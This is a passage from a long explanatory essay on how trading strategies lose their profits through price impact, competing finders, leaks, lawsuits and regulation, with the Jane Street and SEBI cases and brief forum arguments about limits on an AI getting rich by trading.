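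This complicates Fama and French's finding that few mutual funds have a large excess return, because they measured funds after the money had arrived. Berk and Green estimate that about 80% of managers could earn more than a 1.5% fee on the first dollar they invest. The figure is rough because they chose two of their model's parameters by eye to match data on fund survival and flows. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, also argues that the model mishandles changes in a fund's size caused by its own returns. The basic argument requires only that costs per dollar rise with fund size and that investors respond to past results.

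A closed fund keeps its excess return by refusing new money. If the manager in the example had $100 million of their own, they could make the same $3 million without investors, as a 3% excess return on their own capital. An AI agent trading for itself would face the same limit on its total profit as a closed fund. Closing a fund does not stop rivals who find the same strategy from trading it, and their orders use up the same capacity.

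### Outgrowing small opportunities

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, described this limit from experience in February 2026. Six years earlier, Dai had put about 10% of a portfolio into options that would pay off if American shares fell. The pandemic crash began a little more than a week later, and the options returned about ten times their cost, roughly doubling the portfolio. Dai then traded more or less full time for a couple of years, and estimates that the portfolio has grown about ninefold overall. Excluding the initial doubling, it grew about 4.5-fold, or 28% a year, compared with about 15% a year for the American share market.

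Dai later cut back, partly because the portfolio had grown so large that it was too hard to buy or sell enough of a small company's shares or options without moving the price, and partly because markets seemed to have become more efficient. Dai calls the figures very rough and says that luck is hard to rule out. But the difficulty of trading at that size does not depend on the exact return, and it fits the square-root law well.

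In the formula, the best order size is proportional to the volume traded. The earlier example, with a best size of $4 million, corresponds to a share with a σ of 2% and daily trading of about $180 million. For a company with the same σ but only $2 million of trading a day, the best size is $45,000 and the profit is $45. Even if the mispricing is twice as large, the best size is only $180,000 and the profit is $360. That may be worth an hour's work for an amateur, but it would hardly affect a portfolio of $50 million.

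People on an AI safety forum have used the same point to argue that an AI could not get rich very quickly by trading. One participant suggested that a highly capable AI might make 2% a day by anticipating other traders. At that rate, $10,000 would become about $1.5 million in a year and $32 billion in three. Another replied that the number of mispriced shares is limited, as is the number for sale at the wrong price.

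### Many small strategies, or other kinds of business

Someone on the forum replied that an AI could look for another mispriced share. A human trader has limited attention, but an AI can run more copies of itself, each handling opportunities too small to interest a large fund. A thousand separate trades like the one in the table, each making $4,000, would earn $4 million. Even the $45 trade may be worth making for an agent that costs little to run.

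But extra signals add capacity only if they lead to different trades. If two signals predict the same rise in the same share at the same time, the best total order is still $4 million, not $8 million. *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* finds that the capacity of a combination of strategies depends on the average correlation between them. When the correlation is low, more of the orders cancel out, as they do in Medallion's shared model, so the combination can hold more money.

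Because profit grows with the cube of the edge, a strategy with half the edge earns only an eighth as much. If weak signals are more than eight times as common as signals twice as strong, most of the money is in the weak ones, and an agent that can search widely has a large advantage. If they are less common than that, most of the money is in a few strong strategies. Fees and spreads also make the weakest signals worthless at any trade size.

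The total is limited too, though it is large. A forum participant once estimated that an AI with the entire high-frequency trading business would make only a billion or two a year. That now looks much too low. One firm, Hudson River Trading, had record trading revenue of $11.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Eastmoney's *Hudson River Trading第二季度交易收入达到创纪录的114亿美元* (2026). The firm has to pay for people and computers out of that revenue, but an AI that took even a small part of such a business would be rich. Another participant pointed out that if the AI took too much, other people might become afraid to trade. Volume would then fall, and so would the capacity of the AI's strategies.

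An AI could also earn money outside financial markets. One forum commenter thought the most lucrative use of a powerful AI would be to start a company around an important new product. A company can earn money by making something people want, without having to find mispriced assets. But demand limits its income much as trading volume limits a trader's. A secret process that saves $1 per unit is worth about $50 million a year if customers buy 50 million units a year, and the company would probably have to cut its price to sell many more.

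Building a factory and finding customers also take much longer than buying shares, so the profits compound more slowly. Writing software or doing other remote work avoids most of that delay. An AI's income from such work would depend on how much computing power it could rent and what other AI systems charged for the same work.

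## What a second finder does to the profits

The trader in the earlier example expects to gain 0.30% on a share before price impact, pays an average impact cost of 0.10% on a $1 million order, and makes the largest profit, $4,000, by buying $4 million. Now suppose a competitor finds the same signal and wants to buy the same share at the same time.

### Sharing one trade

Suppose that n traders have the same forecast, and each decides how much to buy without seeing the others' orders. If the orders fill side by side, everyone pays the same average impact cost, c√Q per dollar, where Q is now the total that all of them buy. A trader who buys q dollars' worth makes

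q(a − c√Q)

One more dollar earns this trader a − c√Q, but it also raises the cost of the other dollars they are buying, by qc/(2√Q) in all. The trader stops where the two amounts are equal. Because the traders are alike, q is Q/n, and so

√Q = 2na / (c(2n + 1)), with a total profit of aQ / (2n + 1)

| Users | Total bought | Total profit | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 million | $4,000 | $4,000 |
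| 2 | $5.76 million | $3,456 | $1,728 |
| 3 | $6.61 million | $2,834 | $945 |
| 5 | $7.44 million | $2,029 | $406 |
| 10 | $8.16 million | $1,166 | $117 |
| 100 | $8.91 million | $133 | $1.33 |

When a second trader starts using the strategy, the first loses 57% of their profit, or $2,272. Most of that goes to the second trader, and the other $544 goes to the people who sell shares to the two traders at higher prices. The traders lose this $544 because each ignores how much their own buying raises the other's costs. If they agreed to buy $2 million each, each would make $2,000. But either could then make $2,300 by buying about $3.25 million instead, which would cut the other's profit to $1,420.

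When a strategy has many users, each one's profit falls roughly with the square of their number, so doubling the number of users cuts each one's profit to about a quarter. With ten users, each makes 3% of what a sole user would.

People who use secret strategies may do worse than this, because they do not know about each other. If two traders each believe they are alone, each buys $4 million and makes only $685. If three do so, each loses about $1,860, even though the forecast was correct. *Trading in Crowded Markets* (2025) analyses markets in which traders misjudge how many others share their information. A trader who keeps good records would notice that costs had risen and would buy less. Rising costs may be the first sign that a competitor has started using the strategy.

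The order of trading also matters. If the first trader finishes buying before the second starts, the first makes the whole $4,000. By then the price has risen by 0.30%, so the second has nothing to gain. Traders who suspect they share a signal therefore have a reason to hurry that a sole user lacks.

### Why a lone trader can be patient

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) gives the standard model of a sole user of a strategy. One trader, the insider, knows what a share will be worth at the end of the day. Noise traders buy and sell random amounts. Market makers see only the total of everyone's orders and set the price at what they expect the share to be worth, given that total. They break even on average, so the insider's profits come from the noise traders' losses.

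Let s be the standard deviation of the share's final worth around its opening price, and u the standard deviation of the noise traders' net orders over the day. If all trading takes place in one auction, the insider's expected profit is su/2. If s is $2 and u is 100,000 shares, the expected profit is $100,000. An insider who knows that the share is worth $2 more than its price buys 100,000 shares, which raises the price by $1 on average.

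If trading is continuous, the expected profit doubles to su, or $200,000. The insider buys in many small lots and pays the final price only for the last of them. Market makers cannot tell these lots from random orders, so the price comes to reflect the insider's information at a steady rate, half of it by midday and all of it by the close.

Doubling other people's noise trading doubles the insider's profit without making prices less informative, because the insider also trades twice as much. Vives (2009), in *Price and information dynamics in financial markets*, adds that the insider has no reason to add random orders as further disguise, unless the law requires them to disclose each trade before making the next.

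In Kyle's model, price impact is proportional to order size rather than to its square root, so these amounts are not comparable with those in the table above. The model is useful because it shows that a lone trader earns more by waiting, as long as nobody else is about to trade on the same information.

### A race between identical traders

Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, put several insiders into Kyle's market, all of whom know exactly what the share will be worth. In a single auction, adding a second insider reduces total insider profit only slightly. Solving Kyle's equations for two insiders gives a combined profit of about $94,000 in the example, compared with $100,000 for one.

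Frequent auctions double a lone insider's profit, but they eliminate nearly all the profit when there are two insiders. Each insider knows that if they spread their buying over the day, the other's buying will raise the price before they finish, so both buy more in the first auction. Market makers expect this burst of informed orders and adjust the price quickly. As the time between auctions approaches zero, all the information enters the price immediately and neither insider can profit from it.

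Holden and Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Risk aversion, imperfect competition, and long-lived information*, stress that two insiders are enough for this result. They also find that a lone insider who dislikes risk trades quickly even without a competitor, because later prices are uncertain. So a quick profit followed by a rapid price adjustment does not prove that a rival exists.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the insiders have exactly the same information, receive it at the same moment and know about each other. The last assumption often fails for a secret strategy, and a finder who doesn't know a rival exists will go on trading slowly. Holden and Subrahmanyam note that identical information is a reasonable assumption for insiders at one company but less so for analysts, who probably reach different conclusions.

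### How much similarity matters

Foster and Viswanathan (1996), in *Strategic Trading When Agents Forecast the Forecasts of Others*, gave each informed trader a different noisy estimate of the share's value. The estimates can be nearly the same, unrelated or anything in between, and traders learn about one another's estimates from the order flow. Back, Cao and Willard (2000), in *Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders*, solved the version with continuous trading. No one had proved that Foster and Viswanathan's original version always has an equilibrium until Choi and Larsen (2026) did so in *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders*. They also showed that the original version's results approach those of Back and colleagues as trading becomes more frequent.

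In Choi and Larsen's formulation, the share's worth is the sum of several pieces of information, and each trader knows one piece. For two traders whose pieces have correlation r, the equation for continuous trading has an exact solution. At time t, with the day running from 0 to 1, the fraction of the original uncertainty that remains in the price is

1 / (1 − k ln(1 − t)), where k = (1 + r) / (1 − r)

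The informed traders' profits follow from this, because they equal the noise traders' losses. The table uses the same $2 and 100,000 shares as before and a trading day of six and a half hours. "Alone" means the first trader has the same information but no informed competitor.

| Correlation | Time until half the uncertainty is gone | First trader's profit alone | Profit with a second trader | Fall |
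|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours 6 minutes | $141,000 | $92,000 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 1 hour 51 minutes | $173,000 | $94,000 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 20 minutes | $195,000 | $73,000 | 63% |
| 0.99 | 2 minutes | $199,000 | $38,000 | 81% |
| 0.999 | 12 seconds | $200,000 | $17,000 | 91% |
| Approaching 1 | None | $200,000 | $0 | 100% |

A strategy's profit therefore depends on how similar the finders' information is, as well as on how many finders there are. A competitor with unrelated information about the same share takes about a third of the first trader's profit, and a near copy takes over four-fifths. The profit falls to zero only when the two traders have identical information. At a correlation of 0.99, each still keeps about a fifth of what they could have made alone. Similarity matters in the same way in Meng and Chen's model of AI investors. Two copies of one AI model with the same data would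 probably be near the bottom of the table.

Traders with different information trade more slowly because their orders reveal some of what they know. Vives explains that a trader who already knows one piece can learn more from the order flow than the market makers can. Buying aggressively therefore reveals more to the rival than to the market, so each trader would prefer the other to go first. They wait more late in the day, when the price already reflects most of the information they share and they mainly disagree. Back and colleagues proved that, after some point, prices are less informative than they would have been with a single insider who knew everything. If the two pieces of information have a correlation of 0.9, this is true only in the last five minutes or so, but if they are unrelated, it is true all day.

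Theorists disagree about whether shared information makes people trade faster. In *Trading in Crowded Markets*, traders who share more information trade less aggressively, and markets become less liquid. If they share only errors, they become more willing to trade with each other, and liquidity improves. These traders rely on one another to take the other side of a trade, and it is hard to find a seller when everybody has the same good reason to buy. Kyle's insiders, by contrast, can always trade with the market makers.

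### A test on real fund managers

In *Alpha Decay* (2017), Di Mascio, Lines and Naik tested these theories on 692 portfolios belonging to pension funds and other institutions. Their data covered every trade from 2001 to mid-2013, about 1.15 million orders worth $1.8 trillion. They assumed that a manager who bought a stock for the first time in at least 18 months had just learned something about it.

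The newly bought shares earned an average excess return of 0.36% in the first month. The monthly return then declined with a half-life of about four months, reaching zero after about a year. That half-life applies to the information behind one purchase and not to a whole strategy, because a good manager can keep finding new information. The managers also bought slowly, as informed traders with different signals do in the models. On average they held a third of their final position after one month, half after two and 90% after eight.

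Di Mascio and colleagues used the number of analysts covering a share as a rough measure of how many informed competitors a manager had, and the agreement among the analysts' price targets as a measure of how similar those competitors' information was. In the first three months, managers placed orders about 25% larger when the number of analysts was one standard deviation higher, and about 5% larger when agreement was one standard deviation higher. The excess return was close to 40% lower in each case.

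These results fit the prediction that profits fall as rivals become more numerous and more similar. But the evidence is indirect. An analyst who publishes a forecast also informs the market, which would reduce a fund manager's excess return even if no rival fund had the same idea. Di Mascio and colleagues also could not rule out that some managers kept buying because they kept receiving related news, though they argue that this would not explain why managers traded faster when they had more competition.

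### When users have to sell together

A second user also adds a risk that a sole user does not face. In the week of August 6, 2007, many hedge funds that traded shares using statistical models suffered unprecedented losses. Khandani and Lo (2007) proposed in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* that a large fund or bank trading desk had to sell a portfolio in a hurry, perhaps because its lenders demanded money. Other funds held similar portfolios, so the sale pushed prices against them too.

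These funds were market-neutral, meaning they bought some shares and bet against others in roughly equal amounts, to avoid depending on the overall market. A fund that closes such a portfolio sells the first group and buys back the second. Any fund with the same positions then loses on both, even if the overall market has not moved.

Suppose ten funds hold the same positions, each with $4 of shares and $4 of bets against other shares for every dollar of its own money. One fund has to close positions equal to a quarter of a day's trading in each share. If a share's typical daily movement is 2%, the square-root law gives a price impact of 2% × √0.25, or 1%, and the other nine funds each lose 8% of their money. If that loss makes each of them close as much as the first, the total traded is ten times as large and the price impact is √10 times as large, or about 3.2%. The loss grows to about 25%,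 even if all the funds' forecasts are right.

Khandani and Lo (2011) later used simulated portfolios and records of individual trades to reconstruct the events. They found signs that funds had begun to sell in July, and that selling was particularly heavy from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on August 1 and from the opening until 1 p.m. on August 6. A simulated market-making strategy, which buys when others are selling and sells when they are buying, lost money that week, though it made money before and after. Khandani and Lo concluded that real market makers had withdrawn some of their money starting on August 8, when the funds most needed someone to trade with. In such a week, trades would probably move prices more than in the example.

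Khandani and Lo inferred all this from prices and trades, without seeing the funds' positions, and they called their account of the two episodes a conjecture. The evidence that many funds lost money at once is much firmer than the evidence about who sold first. Medallion still made a large profit in 2007, so a fund can go through a week like this one and still have a profitable year.

The danger is greatest for users who borrow heavily, and it is hard to see in advance. A strategy's past returns may look very steady because none of its users has yet had to sell. Someone who believes their strategy is still secret would base their borrowing on those returns and borrow too much.

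### Profits that survive without secrecy

Some profits last for years even though every competitor knows the strategy. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund whose shares trade in New York, both of which follow the S&P 500 index of American shares. When the price of one rises, the other almost always follows, so anyone who buys the second before it moves makes a nearly riskless profit. Professional traders have understood this for decades.

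Competition cut the time a trader had to profit from a gap between the two prices, from a median of 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 to seven in 2011, but the median profit from a gap hardly changed. Budish and colleagues estimated the total profit from this one pair at about $75 million a year.

Exchanges process orders one at a time. If ten firms react to the same price movement, the first order to arrive trades at the old price, and the other nine arrive too late. The winner makes the whole profit, so the formula for n users who share a trade does not apply. Firms therefore compete on speed. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut the round trip from 16 thousandths of a second to 13. In Budish and colleagues' model, firms spend on speed until the spending uses up the profit, much as traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model pay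 for information until it is no longer worth buying.

Ordinary trading records show who won a race to trade but not who lost, so competitors are hard to count. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) also obtained the London Stock Exchange's records of failed orders, covering about nine weeks in 2015. Each of the largest companies' shares had about one race a minute, typically decided within 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up roughly a fifth of all trading, and six firms won more than 80% of them. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that such races were worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. They extrapolated this figure from one exchange and did not subtract what the firms spend on speed.

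The six London firms could have published their strategy without losing much, because their rivals already knew it and still arrived too late.

The effect of a second finder can also depend on speed. A first finder who is faster than the newcomer can keep most of the profit, while a slower one may lose nearly all of it at once, instead of the 57% lost in the example of two equal users. But an advantage of a few millionths of a second helps only when the whole opportunity lasts for a moment. The managers in Di Mascio and colleagues' data took months to build their positions, so such an advantage would have been worth almost nothing to them.

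## How strategies leak out

The second trader in these examples could have found the strategy independently, or it could have leaked from the first. A leak may reveal the complete method or only that there is something worth looking for, and it may reach one rival or all of them.

### Published research

Academic journals publish trading methods in full, so they offer the best measurements of what happens to a method once everyone can read it. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) collected 97 characteristics that earlier studies had found to predict which shares would do best. All can be calculated from public data. One is momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well.

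For most of the predictors, McLean and Pontiff simulated buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest. They then compared three periods: the years covered by the original study, the gap between the end of its data and its publication (56 months on average), and the time after publication (13 years on average, ending in 2013). Their regression was

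R = α + β₁S + β₂P + e

R is a predictor's return in a given month, and α is its average return in the original study's period. S is 1 in the months between the end of the data and publication, P is 1 after publication, and each is 0 otherwise, so β₁ and β₂ measure how far returns fell in each later period.

| Period | Estimated monthly return | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original study's data | 0.582% | |
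| After the data, before publication | 0.432% | −26% |
| After publication | 0.245% | −58% |

An investor who put $100 million into the favoured shares and bet the same amount against the others would have made about $7.0 million a year in the original periods and $2.9 million a year after publication, before trading costs.

Luck probably explains much of the first fall. Researchers who test many patterns tend to publish the ones that look best, and some of those look good only by chance. That luck does not carry over to new data, so returns should drop as soon as the original data end, even if nobody reads the study. Publication cannot change how lucky the researchers were, so McLean and Pontiff attribute the further fall of 32 points (58 − 26) to investors who learned about the pattern and traded on it.

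"Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?" found that strategies' returns were 26% lower between the end of the original study's sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. It treats the 32-point difference as a lower limit on the effect of informed trading, because some traders read drafts before publication and their trading would have contributed to the first fall. If luck in the original sample accounts for the whole 26%, the true return was 74% of the apparent one, and publication removed 32/74 of it, or 43%. If luck accounts for none, informed trading removed 58%. The most that one trader can earn grows with the cube of the edge, so these falls would cut that maximum by 82% and 93%.

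Other changes after publication suggest that people were trading on the research. Trading volume rose in the shares concerned, and investors increased their bets against those with poor predicted returns. A published predictor's returns began to move more closely with those of other published predictors and less closely with those of unpublished ones, as one would expect if the same investors were using all the published predictors. Returns after publication were lower for predictors that were cheap to exploit. The decline in returns remained when McLean and Pontiff allowed for a general downward trend over time.

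These averages cover many years, so they are a poor measure of speed. McLean and Pontiff point out that some investors may not read a study until years after it appears. A trading firm can avoid leaking a pattern this way by not publishing it, but an academic may still find and publish the same pattern.

### Patterns that nobody published

Jacobs and Müller (2020) extended the comparison to 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Investors elsewhere can read the same journals, so publication alone is evidently not enough to erode a strategy's profits. Investors must also find it worthwhile to trade on the research, and betting against shares is expensive or difficult in many countries.

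Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) pose a more serious challenge to the 32 points in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* They tested 29,000 accounting ratios by computer and kept those with a t-statistic above 2, meaning that the average return was more than twice its standard error. About half of the return remained after the original sample period, as with the published predictors, and the decline happened at a similar speed.

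If unpublished patterns fade about as much as published ones, publication may not be the main cause of the decline. Luck is one alternative, since about 1,300 of the 29,000 ratios would have t-statistics above 2 or below -2 even if all of them were useless. Investors may also have found the patterns without help from journals. Chen and colleagues' search turned up themes such as company investment and the issuing of new shares decades before academics published them, and a trading firm could have run a similar search.

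Chen and colleagues' results do not show that secrecy is worthless. These ratios were unpublished but not secret, since anyone with a standard accounting database and a computer could have found them. Some probably also resemble published predictors, in which case investors who traded on the published ones would have reduced the returns on both. The results suggest that keeping quiet about a pattern in widely used data gives little protection. They are much weaker evidence about strategies that depend on private data or expensive experiments.

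An investor also cannot assume that the surviving half is a stable payment for risk. Chen and colleagues found that predictors with peer-reviewed explanations based on risk or economic models did worse than the others after the original sample period.

### Departing staff and the law

A journal article describes how a strategy can leak when an employee joins a rival. The employee may know the whole system, including which ideas failed and how the firm places its orders, and can start using that knowledge immediately. The two researchers who left Renaissance for Millennium in 2003 are one example.

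In the United States, a firm can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. A lawyer quoted by Claims Journal (2024) said the law is broad enough to cover trading strategies. The firm has to show that its method is valuable because others do not know it, and that it made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The act does not prohibit independent discovery or reverse engineering, so a rival who works out the strategy from public data may use it.

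Firms also use contracts to protect their strategies. The trading firm Jane Street requires its staff to sign confidentiality agreements. One of these covered even information held in an employee's "mind or memory", but excluded general skills, knowledge and experience. A trader who has spent five years in a market may not be able to separate confidential information from general knowledge, and a court may also struggle to do so.

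A non-compete agreement avoids this problem by keeping the person out of rival firms for a fixed period, whatever they know. A one-year ban protects a larger part of a strategy's value when the strategy fades quickly. In a year, a signal with the 58-month half-life in Meng and Chen's model loses 13% of its excess return, while one with the 18-month half-life loses 37%. Jane Street does not usually require non-competes and attributes this to its collaborative culture.

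The remaining defence is to tell fewer people. According to Jane Street's *Amended Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against two former traders, one had advised against using interns on a valuable strategy, and the other had suggested leaving its profits out of the firm's internal accounts in case they attracted attention. But employees who do not know about a strategy cannot help to improve it in the way that employees at Renaissance can.

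### Jane Street against Millennium

The two traders, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, left Jane Street for Millennium in February 2024. Jane Street sued them and Millennium that April, alleging that the traders had taken a strategy no competitor was known to use.

In Jane Street's account, research began in 2018, but the strategy reached its full potential only in 2023, after the firm had risked a lot of money on trades to test how the market behaved. The team grew from five people to about 25, and profits rose several times over in the second half of 2023. In March 2024, the month after Schadewald left, profits fell by more than 50%. Jane Street's broker also paused its orders twice that month and told the firm about another client, whose trades Jane Street believed copied its own.

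Both traders denied using Jane Street's secrets. According to Bloomberg's *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024), Schadewald replied that they could not have cost Jane Street more than $150 million in February and March, because they had made only about $4 million for Millennium by mid-April. He suggested that Jane Street had instead lost money by taking extreme risks.

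If the $4 million is correct, it is hard to explain Jane Street's loss by copying alone. In the earlier example of a shared trade, the first trader loses 1.3 times what the second gains, or about five times if neither knows about the other. Here Jane Street's loss would be more than 37 times the traders' gain. Options may behave differently from the shares in that example, and the $4 million is the traders' own figure. Even so, a single bad month is weak evidence that a competitor has arrived.

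Later results weakened Jane Street's case further. According to a defence filing described in Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024), Jane Street's team had its best results ever in the months after the traders left. The market was growing quickly, so Jane Street might have made even more without a competitor, but the alleged leak clearly did not destroy the business.

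The defendants also argued that the strategy was textbook material. Jane Street replied that if so, Millennium's other traders would already have been using it, and produced a text message in which Schadewald mocked them for all using "the same dumb strategies". This is reasonable evidence that the method was not obvious, though a fund may also know a method and not use it because of its risk limits.

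The judge, Paul Engelmayer, refused to ban the traders from using the disputed strategy while the case continued, because money could compensate Jane Street later. He initially doubted that the firm had identified a trade secret, but he threw out the defendants' claims that it had sued in bad faith. The parties settled in December 2024 on undisclosed terms. No court decided whether the strategy was a trade secret or whether anyone had taken it.

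### What the lawsuit gave away

Jane Street blacked out the description of the strategy in its public filings. But at a hearing on April 19, 2024, the defendants' lawyers accidentally revealed that it involved options in India. It also emerged that the strategy had made $1 billion in 2023. A lawyer for Jane Street had warned at the hearing that even naming the country would lead others to start "picking apart" the details.

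The hearing revealed where to look and how much there was to find, which gave every trading firm a better idea of whether a search would be profitable. It did not reveal the method, and there is no sign that it ended Jane Street's profits. According to The Economic Times' *Jane Street disputes Sebi’s findings after Rs 4,840 crore freeze*, the firm's revenue from Indian share derivatives (contracts, such as options, whose value depends on share prices) was $2.3 billion in 2024.

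Suing over a secret strategy may deter other employees from leaving with one, but it is a poor way to keep that strategy secret, because the firm usually has to reveal more of it as the case goes on. Judge Engelmayer ordered Jane Street to give the former traders a more detailed description of its strategy. Claims Journal notes that just before the settlement the two sides were exchanging evidence for a trial, which could have made more of the strategy public.

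### The Indian regulator's order

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) began examining Jane Street because of news reports about the lawsuit, according to its order, reproduced in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). SEBI already had suspicions, though. Reuters' *How Indian regulators struggled to contain Jane Street's trading machine* describes an informal inquiry in the second half of 2023, and the exchange began sending SEBI data on the firm that November.

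On July 3, 2025, SEBI barred Jane Street from the Indian market and impounded ₹48.4 billion, about $567 million. It alleged that the firm had manipulated share indices on 21 days. SEBI's main example was January 17, 2024, when options on an index of bank shares expired.

That morning, Jane Street bought about $530 million of bank shares and futures (agreements to buy the shares later at a fixed price). At the same time, it built an options position that would gain if the index fell. The position was equivalent to a $3.9 billion bet against the index, about seven times the value of the purchases. In the afternoon, Jane Street sold the shares and futures, and made about $88 million on the options.

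SEBI alleges that the purchases held the index up while Jane Street bought options on it, and that the sales then pushed the index down. Trading in the options that day was equivalent to 353 times the trading in the shares, so a trader who could move the smaller market could profit in the much larger one. Over 18 of the 21 days, Jane Street lost about $23 million on shares and futures and made about $520 million on options. SEBI saw no sensible reason for such losses except manipulation.

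Jane Street denies this. It told Reuters that it was doing "basic index arbitrage trading", which means profiting when the price of an index contract differs from the prices of the shares in the index. In October 2026, its lawyer told the appeal tribunal that the bank shares had risen when Jane Street was selling them, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026).

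SEBI issued the interim order without a hearing, based on what the evidence appeared to show. Jane Street deposited the money and SEBI lifted the ban, but in early October 2026 the firm had still not resumed trading in India. On October 21, the tribunal reserved its decision on whether SEBI must hand over more of its records, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). SEBI said its investigation was continuing, so the manipulation charge remains an allegation.

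### Whether the profit came from a discovery

If SEBI is right about those 21 days, the firm profited by moving a price rather than predicting one. The law would then deter rivals from copying the method, and the firm would mainly need to hide it from the regulator.

But even if SEBI won its case completely, most of Jane Street's profit in India would remain unexplained. Jane Street made $4.23 billion there from January 2023 to March 2025, and the alleged manipulation accounts for about 12% of it. SEBI has said it still has to investigate the other days.

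It is also unclear whether the trades in SEBI's order belong to the strategy in the lawsuit. Ten of the 21 days fall between August 2023 and January 2024, when Jane Street says the strategy's profits were multiplying. Another is March 6, 2024, one of the days the broker paused Jane Street's orders. The overlap in dates is weak evidence of a connection, because the firm was most active on days when options expired and would have had many reasons to trade then.

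The square-root law gives a rough estimate of what the alleged push could have earned. Jane Street's purchases on the morning of January 17 came to about 6% of that day's trading in the banks' shares and futures. If the shares typically move 2% a day and Y is 1, buying that much raises prices by about 0.5%. On an options position equivalent to $3.9 billion, a 0.5% move is worth about $19 million, or roughly a fifth of the day's profit.

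The rest could have come from a good forecast or from luck. Bank shares opened sharply lower that day, apparently because of disappointing results from HDFC Bank, and ended lower still. SEBI chose the day because it was Jane Street's most profitable in these options, so luck probably contributed more than usual. The estimate could also be too low, because buying nearly all the banks in an index at once may move the index more than the law for single shares implies.

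Jane Street's descriptions of its trading are hard to reconcile. In the American lawsuit, it called its strategy counterintuitive and said its staff had at first found the results hard to believe, but it described its trading to the Indian authorities as basic arbitrage. Both descriptions can be true if the two cases concern different trades, but then we can learn little about the secret strategy from the Indian order.

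Market conditions probably explain much of Jane Street's profit. Amateur investors in India lost $21 billion on derivatives in the three years to March 2024. In Kyle's model, a surge in uninformed trading raises an informed trader's profit even if the trader discovers nothing new. The Economic Times reports that foreign firms and professional traders using algorithms earned more than ₹610 billion in the last of those years. Jane Street earned ₹365 billion over 27 months, so other firms must have earned a large share without its strategy. Schadewald complained that Jane Street seemed to be claiming the market's size and inefficiency as its secret.

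The $1 billion is therefore a poor measure of what a secret strategy is worth. Some of it may have come from a real discovery, but anyone with fast computers and enough capital could have made money in that market.

### What trades and filings reveal

SEBI's investigation also shows how hard it is to work out a strategy from trades. The regulator had records that identified the account behind every order, and it could ask Jane Street for explanations. It still took 15 months from the start of its formal examination to issue its order against the firm.

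People who studied these records may have disagreed about them. Kochuveedan (2026), in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, reports the firm's claim that two surveillance reports from late 2024, one by the exchange and one by SEBI staff, found no manipulation. By February 2025, a new SEBI team had reached the opposite view.

A rival normally sees only anonymous trades. It may notice that a price tends to move at a certain time of day, but not which orders belong together or what prompted them. Jane Street claimed in its lawsuit that the market was too opaque for an outsider to identify or copy its trading.

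A broker sees more than the public does because it knows which client sent each order. Jane Street learned about the other trader from its broker, and the same broker could presumably have told others about Jane Street. While still at the firm, Schadewald urged colleagues not to discuss the strategy with brokers or friends. A firm can also split its orders among several brokers so that none sees the whole pattern.

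Regulators can make private trading records public. SEBI's order lists Jane Street's purchases of each bank's shares, with start and end times to the second, far more detail than a competitor could have reconstructed. In September 2026, SEBI accused two related Indian firms of distorting futures prices to profit from options on smaller companies, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). There is no evidence that the firms learned the method from the Jane Street order.

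Routine filings are slower and less detailed. In the United States, investment managers with more than $100 million in listed shares must publish most of their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter. They do not have to list their bets against shares or anything they bought and sold within the quarter. These filings are of almost no use to rivals of a fund like Medallion, which holds many positions for seconds.

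A slow investor has more to lose from disclosure. A purchase may become public between one and a half and four and a half months later, depending on when in the quarter it was made. For the managers in Di Mascio and colleagues' data, whose excess returns had a half-life of about four months, roughly half to three-quarters of the gain would still be to come. After one and a half months, the managers typically held less than half of their final position, so anyone who copied them then would have raised the price of the shares they had yet to buy. But a filing does not include the manager's reasons for buying, and a copier would have to wait for another filing to learn about the manager's next idea.

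## How long independent rediscovery took before AI

A strategy that never leaks can still lose its value, because a competitor may find it independently. A strategy's exclusive period is the time from when someone first finds it to when a competitor first uses it. How long it lasts depends mainly on how many competitors are searching and how hard the strategy is to find.

### A simple model

Suppose that N rivals are looking for a secret, and each finds it at a constant rate of r per year. The chance that one particular rival has not found it after t years is e^(−rt). If the rivals search independently, the chance that none of them has found it is the product of N such terms:

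P(still exclusive after t years) = e^(−Nrt)

The mean exclusive period is 1/(Nr), and the half-life is ln 2 / (Nr), or about 69% of the mean. With 20 rivals (N) who each find the secret at a rate of 0.01 a year (r), the mean is 5 years and the half-life is 3.5 years. About 14% of such secrets would still be exclusive after ten years. Doubling N or r would halve both the mean and the half-life.

The model assumes that all secrets are equally hard to find, that the rate of discovery never changes, and that rivals make discoveries independently. Real rivals often use the same tools and data. If the 20 rivals formed two groups of ten, and each group's members always made discoveries simultaneously, they would count as only two searchers. The mean exclusive period would rise to 50 years, but ten competitors would arrive at once when it ended. If the first finder also uses the same tools and data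 as the rivals, the exclusive period will probably be short, because whatever led the finder to the secret will soon lead the rivals to it too.

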